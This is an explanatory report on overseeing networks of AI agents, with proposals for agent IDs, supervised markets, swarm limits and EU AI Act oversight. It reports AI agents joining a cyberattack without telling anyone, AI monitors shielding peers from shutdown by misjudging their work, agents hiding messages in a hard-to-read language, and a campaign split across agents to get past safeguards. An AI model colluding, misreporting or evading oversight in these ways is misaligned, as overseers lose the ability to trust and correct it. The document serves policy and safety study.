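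Such a rule could be abused. An agent losing a race could falsely accuse the leader to delay it, and an outsider who took control of one agent, as a researcher did in *Agents of Chaos*, could use its powers against the others. Letting agents ask for a check is safer than letting them punish each other.

Drexler and the DeepMind researchers also disagree about communication. Drexler wants to limit connections between systems to make collusion harder, while the researchers want open channels so that agents can warn each other. A designer could combine the two approaches by restricting messages between agents while giving every agent a direct line to a person, like the one DeepMind's agents had, which nobody was reading.

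Current agents may also be better suited to Drexler's services than to DeepMind's conference. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with well-defined requests and answers. Such exchanges are also the easiest for people to inspect. Agents have more trouble treating each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### When checkers side with each other

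The 95 per cent figure above is too optimistic, because DeepMind's agents shared a model and so probably shared some blind spots. Adding checkers that use the same model can't make up for those. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that bad behaviour might also become correlated across copies of a model as they work.

DeepMind's prover-theta and prover-beta ran on the same model but behaved differently, presumably because they had different experiences during the run. By contrast, most of the OpenAI agents that had spent hours on the message board soon joined the attack on Hugging Face, and none told a human. The two groups differed in their models, safeguards and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show what makes agents object. But DeepMind's agents had a complaint line, which they used, and some of OpenAI's agents considered reporting the attack but saw no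 way to do it.

A checker might also recognise a fault and conceal it. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.2. Fortune (2026) reports that AI managers may misjudge other agents' work if they think a bad review could get those agents shut down. Dawn Song, who led the study, wrote that if a monitor protects its peers, "the entire oversight architecture breaks". But Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) notes that some critics think the results may reflect the experiment's design more than cooperation among AIs.

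DeepMind's whistleblowers, by contrast, reported other agents running on the same model and demanded penalties. Both findings could be right, because losing credit for a proof is a much milder threat than shutdown. Overseers could reduce the risk by not telling a checker what will happen to an agent that fails. They could also occasionally give the checker work with known faults to see whether it reports them.

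Dividing work among agents can also hide its purpose. Anderson describes a hacking group that split a cyber campaign among several agents to get past their safeguards. An agent that sees only one harmless-looking step has little reason to refuse it. Drexler's arrangement also limits each machine to its part of the plan, but it lets the overseer see the whole plan, which in this campaign only the hackers knew.

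Overseers can't always read the messages either. According to Barkley, Emergence said that the agents in its simulation tried to conceal what they were doing and developed a language that human observers found hard to understand. Even METR, which had nearly all of OpenAI's relevant transcripts, lacked a small part of the communication related to the attack.

Drexler himself warned that linked services might together develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and called for more research on how to avoid this. His design also needs somebody with authority over the whole network to choose different models, restrict their connections and make sure that people read the reports. The city council in the timetable example has that authority, but there may be nobody who has it in a marketplace where thousands of customers' agents deal with sellers' agents.

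## Proposals for overseeing whole networks of agents

When a network's agents belong to thousands of owners, nobody can read all the logs or stop all the machines. Researchers, commentators and lawmakers have proposed making agents carry identities and leave records, having them do business in supervised markets, banning large groups of them, and requiring human oversight of the riskiest systems. Supervised markets and bans on large groups both depend on identities, because nobody can fine or count agents without knowing whose they are.

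### Identities and records

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues compare agents to drivers. Driving lessons make each driver safer, but roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates. Much AI safety research resembles driving lessons, because it tries to improve the agent itself. Chan and colleagues want developers to build the equivalent of this road equipment for agents as well, and call it agent infrastructure.

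"Identity binding" would work like a number plate, linking an agent or its actions to a person or company. Someone would verify the owner's identity and then attach it to the agent. The identity needn't be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when, for example, a court asks. "Certification" would let an auditor vouch for a fact about the agent, such as which tools it can use, and withdraw the certificate if the fact changes. An "agent ID" would identify one running copy of an agent and could include both the certificates and the link to the owner. Each copy needs its own ID because two people can run the same model with different instructions, memories and tools.

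Suppose 40 agents reserve every room in a hotel within a minute. Without IDs, they look like 40 unrelated customers. If the IDs show that one agent started the other 39, the hotel can block the whole group and contact the owner. Existing tools can't reliably link agents in this way, because a login identifies an agent to only one website and many internet users may share one network address.

Chan and colleagues also propose separate "channels" for agents. If a malicious message began to spread from agent to agent, a website could close its agent channel and stay open to people. An "oversight layer" would monitor an agent's actions and pass doubtful ones to a person or a trusted program, which could reject them. A company can benefit from an oversight layer even if nobody else has one, whereas IDs are useful only if other companies recognize them. Tennenhouse called for traceable data, and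 these records would make agents' actions traceable too.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. An agent that must identify its owner is risky for a whistleblower to use. If records of agents' activity leak, attackers can learn which websites a rich person's agent visits and plant instructions for it there. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the sites it had certified were less trustworthy than those it hadn't.

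A more basic objection is that an agent doing something forbidden has no reason to show its ID. Hugging Face could have used IDs to learn within minutes that its attackers belonged to OpenAI, instead of nine days after the attack began, but only if the agents had shown their IDs while breaking in. Websites can turn away agents without IDs, but that doesn't stop an agent that passes for a person or gets in through a security flaw. IDs therefore work best for agents that need the other side's cooperation, such as buyers and sellers.

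### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 without most of this infrastructure. People could watch, but only agents were supposed to post. The agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread quickly, and some prominent technologists took them as a sign that machines were starting to organize themselves.

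The best first-hand evidence of the site's size is in *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, which found a database with 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited how fast people could register agents, so an owner could create a million with a simple program. Researchers later counted only the agents whose posts or comments they could find. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covered two weeks, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) used a larger collection. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a later claim from the site's homepage.

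| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Registered agents at the end of January | Wiz |
| About 17,000 | Human owners of those agents | Wiz |
| 55,932 | Agents that posted or commented during two weeks | Li |
| 175,036 | Agents that posted or commented in the larger collection | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
| Over 2.8 million | Agents that the homepage later claimed | *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* |

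Most registered agents therefore seem to have written nothing, and the headline figure was a poor guide to how many were taking part.

The site was also badly insecure. Its founder said he had left all the coding to AI. The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to the database. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what its holder can do, but Moltbook had set no restrictions. Anyone could read the agents' login keys, tens of thousands of email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other companies' services. Anyone could also rewrite posts that thousands of agents would read, and so slip instructions to them. Moltbook needed several attempts to fix all this, and finished about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. An hour after the first fix, Wiz could still edit a live post.

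Outsiders couldn't tell which posts agents had written on their own. A person could send text to the site under an agent's name, and the site couldn't check whether a model had produced it. An owner could also tell a real agent what to write, and while the database was open, a stranger could take over someone else's agent. Li reports that the Network Contagion Research Institute, which analysed about 47,000 early posts, called the question of who had written them "fundamentally ambiguous".

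Li tried to tell from the timing of posts whether a person was prompting an agent. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that typically woke them every four hours or more to look at the site, so an agent that nobody was prompting should post at fairly regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours has the same average gap but scores more than 1, which suggests that a person was prompting it.

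By this test, 15.3 per cent of agents were probably autonomous, 54.8 per cent showed human influence and the rest were unclear. Li could classify only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, fewer than a fifth of the agents in the data. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough, because a person can schedule posts at regular times and an agent may post irregularly when it is busy with other work. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing. But this could mean that attentive owners returned first, whether or not they were writing the posts. Li also checked for promotional language and examined the owners' Twitter accounts, and found that neither was related to the timing.

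Identity binding would have solved part of the problem. Readers could have seen that a thousand agents had the same owner, and Moltbook could have limited registrations. But knowing an agent's owner would not have shown who had written a post. For that, Moltbook would have needed a record from whoever ran the model, showing the owner's instructions as well as the agent's reply, and many owners would object to sharing that. Identities also have to be secure, since a thief with an agent's login key could have posted under its verified name.

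Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook in March, according to Fortune (2026). It praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents, as quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. New terms of service made people solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do (*Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*). The terms settle who should answer for one agent's post, at least between the user and the site, but not how to divide the blame when a hundred agents cause harm together. Had they applied in January, owners would also have had to answer for posts that strangers could have written in their agents' names.

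### Markets with deposits and alarms

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five Google DeepMind researchers, proposes that agents trade work inside supervised markets that are at least partly cut off from the open internet and the real financial system. The researchers worry that agents with limited abilities could together do any task that people routinely do, even if no single agent could. Developers who test agents one at a time might not notice when this happened.

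A job in such a market might go as follows.

1. An owner proves who they are and registers an agent for a role, such as data analyst. The market gives the agent access only to the tools and data that the role requires.
2. Before taking on a high-stakes job, the agent puts down a deposit.
3. The market records the agent's transactions and decisions in a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards.
4. Software checks the finished work against the contract and releases the payment. If the check calls for judgement, another AI system acts as judge.
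5. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent was malicious or negligent, the deposit goes to the injured party or an insurance fund. The market can also block the agent.

Circuit breakers would monitor the market for danger signs, such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents. They could first slow down the busiest agents or raise their fees, and pause all non-essential activity only if that failed. Overseers would have one place to look for trouble, a record to trace it with and several ways to intervene. Tomašev and colleagues also want overseers to be able to stop an agent along with any work it has passed to others, which would address the problem of helpers that keep running after their parent stops.

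The market could also charge agents for the nuisance they cause others. If an agent filled a shared database with text that was 95 per cent repetition, every other agent's searches would become slower and less accurate. A fee that rose with the amount of repetition would make the agent's owner pay for the damage.

Bariach and Law explain why such incentives matter with a story about a hundred fishing boats. After a radio warning of whales ahead, ninety boats turn back and earn nothing, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. Next time, fewer will turn back. Agents built to behave well could lose out in the same way to agents that aren't, so Bariach and Law want people to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents meet as in the agents themselves.

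A deposit could change the result, but it might have to be large. Suppose ignoring the warning earns a boat an extra $1,000, and the harbourmaster catches one offender in ten. An offender then loses a tenth of its deposit on average, so the deposit must exceed $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Small owners may not be able to afford that. If the harbourmaster caught half the offenders, a deposit of just over $2,000 would be enough, so better monitoring makes the market both safer and cheaper to join.

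Supervision also makes the market less useful. Agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but any connection that lets them do so can also let harm spread beyond the market. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people check consequential actions before they take effect, but admit that there could be too many to check. If agents produced a million such actions a day and each check took 30 seconds, the work would require more than a thousand people working eight hours a day. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so owners may prefer a rival market without such checks. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents.

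An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), sorts agent economies by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily activity can cross their boundaries. It predicts that, without intervention, a spontaneous economy with open boundaries will emerge. The main objection to the proposal is that a supervised market would have to attract agents away from that economy, or governments would have to force the agents' owners to use the supervised market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange could halt trading in E-minis because all of it took place there, but no single market handles all trade among AI agents.

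Some harm would also escape notice inside the market. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching the ledger for collusion, such as money that circulates within a group of agents. But rival sellers can keep prices high by watching each other, without ever trading among themselves, and the ledger would then show only ordinary sales to customers. The researchers know that pricing programs can do this and suggest deposits and penalties to deter it, but an overseer would still have to recognize the collusion before taking anyone's deposit.

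Restarting after a halt could be difficult too. Under the proposal, full activity would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The Chicago exchange reopened after five seconds, but regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation of the crash. A market for agents would need to be able to restart before anyone fully understood what had gone wrong.

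Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think that a network might be easier to govern than one very capable machine, because people can regulate the exchanges between agents. This is plausible for a market with a single operator and clear boundaries, but nobody has shown that it works at scale. The researchers call for trials that start with narrow, easily controlled uses.

### A ban on large swarms

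In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, proposes the much simpler rule that governments should outlaw large swarms. He thinks a person needs to follow what the agents are doing and can do so only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten".

He offers the figure as an estimate and cites no experiment for it, but it isn't absurdly low. A person supervising ten agents that each take one action a minute has six seconds to check each action. The same person could follow more agents if the agents worked slowly or did routine jobs, but might struggle with two that wrote code at full speed. The right limit therefore depends on the amount and difficulty of the work to be checked, which a count of agents doesn't measure.

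Davenport's examples are more persuasive than his number. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, he describes a case in which a large group of agents did what its owner wanted. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and said they had solved it. But OpenAI couldn't be sure how they had done it, and couldn't rule out that they had drawn on the private data of a researcher who was close to a solution.

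A strict limit would let a supervisor follow every agent, but large jobs would take much longer. If OpenAI had tested 1,200 agents in groups of ten, at one group a day, the test would have taken four months. It could have hired 120 supervisors and run all the groups at once. But if the agents had found a way to communicate between groups, each supervisor would have seen only a small part of what was happening, as the separate control rooms did in the blackout of 2003.

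Limiting how many agents each owner can have also wouldn't limit the size of a network. With nine agents each, Moltbook's 17,000 owners could have had 153,000, nearly three times as many as posted or commented in the two weeks Li studied. The limit wouldn't necessarily make a break-in less likely either. If each agent has the same small chance of success, 120 owners with ten agents each are as likely to produce a break-in as one owner with 1,200. The limit would help only if it reduced the total number of agents or made it harder for a successful agent to share its method.

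Small groups can do damage too. Two programs pushed up the price of a biology book, and two pricing agents can keep prices high for shoppers. A commenter in the online discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* blames the Hugging Face attack on each agent's own goals, not on a group dynamic. If that were right, a limit on the number of agents would have made the attack smaller without removing its cause. METR's evidence that agents encouraged one another to continue suggests that the number of agents did matter, though probably less than Davenport assumes.

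Governments would also have to define what counts as one agent. An agent may start a helper that runs for five seconds, and one very fast agent can do the work of fifty slow ones. Inspectors would need access to companies' records to count agents, and owners could divide theirs among several firms.

Davenport points out that the DeepMind researchers who studied a hundred agents rely instead on agents to monitor each other, and admit that nobody knows how to arrange this. Their plan depends on channels that people can read, while his would keep groups small enough for people to monitor. A company could reasonably adopt his limit for its riskiest tests, where it owns all the agents and can accept the delay, but the limit is much harder to defend as a general law.

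### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a place at a school or a public benefit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker can build in controls or specify measures for the organization that uses the system.

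The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its results, override or ignore those results, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Under the Act, they should also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control.

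For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and use, so a supervisor above the loop can be enough. Article 14 also doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee, so Davenport's limit of ten would be far stricter. It leaves makers and users to work out what effective oversight means in their case, and they have to pay to build the controls and to train and employ the overseers.

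None of this applies yet. The Act's rules for the sensitive uses it lists, such as hiring and policing, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

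The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and models are broad enough to cover agents, so an agent with a high-risk use will have to meet the high-risk rules. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

### Harm between systems with different owners

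Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a company can't avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk system among several agents. The law firm Freshfields explains that the draft treats connected agents as one system if together they materially influence a high-risk decision. The only exception is for parts that are genuinely separate and do purely procedural or preparatory work. If one agent collects job applications, a second scores them and a third rejects the weakest, the employer can't claim that each is too minor to count.

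The situation is different when the agents have different owners and no common purpose. Suppose an employer's screening system queries a university's agent about whether applicants have finished their degrees. The university's agent answers "no" whenever a result isn't yet in its database, and the employer's system treats this as meaning that the applicant failed. Qualified graduates lose their chance of a job, although each agent followed its instructions. The table applies Article 14 to this example, assuming that the screening system is high-risk and the university's agent is not.

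| What Article 14 says the overseer must be able to do | The employer's own system | The university's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor it | Yes | Only through the answers it sends |
| Interpret its results | Yes | Only if the university explains what "no" means |
| Override its results | Yes | Can ignore an answer but not correct it |
| Stop it | Yes | No |

Article 14 is still useful here, because the employer's overseer can notice the strange rejections and reverse them. It covers harm between owners when that harm passes through someone's high-risk system. But it gives nobody authority over the whole exchange, and it doesn't apply if neither agent is high-risk, as would normally be true of two shops' pricing agents. Competition law is a more natural remedy there, but it generally requires proof of an agreement.

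In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy paper for the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren reaches a similar conclusion about the draft guidelines. They cover agents that jointly serve one high-risk purpose, but not risks that arise when agents under separate control interact without such a purpose. Nugteren notes that Article 72 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to analyse how these interact with other systems, but each maker sees only its own side of an interaction, and makers have no mechanism for sharing their findings. Reports of serious incidents have the same weakness, because each company can describe only what is in its own logs.

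The Act can't require makers to test every combination of agents in advance, because they don't know which agents theirs will meet. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which two models together produced insecure software in 43 per cent of cases, compared with less than 3 per cent when each worked alone. The experiment concerned people who deliberately combine models to do harm, so it doesn't show how often agents would produce such software by accident. It does show that testing each model separately isn't enough to establish that the pair is safe. Nugteren suggests that makers test how their agents behave in typical difficult situations, such as competition or conflicting instructions, and disclose what they haven't tested.

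It would also be hard to find out afterwards which agent was responsible. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that Nugteren describes, the best AI system identified the agent behind a failure 53.5 per cent of the time, and the exact step only 14.2 per cent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure in 15 to 30 per cent of cases. These experts had complete logs, which companies investigating an incident between their agents usually wouldn't have. Nugteren therefore wants agents to carry verifiable identifiers, as Chan and colleagues propose, and companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an exchange.

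*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) raises the problem that reinforcement learning may teach even a single agent to evade its overseers. As agents become more independent, some lawyers would widen the high-risk category. Nugteren describes a proposal by Yousefi and colleagues to classify any sufficiently autonomous agent as high-risk, whatever its use. She thinks the idea deserves serious consideration but wants regulators to look also at which tools an agent can use, since one that can only search the web is much less dangerous than one that can move money. Widening the category would bring many more agents under Article 14, and each would have an overseer who could stop it. But every overseer would still work for one owner, so the employer's overseer could not stop the university's agent.
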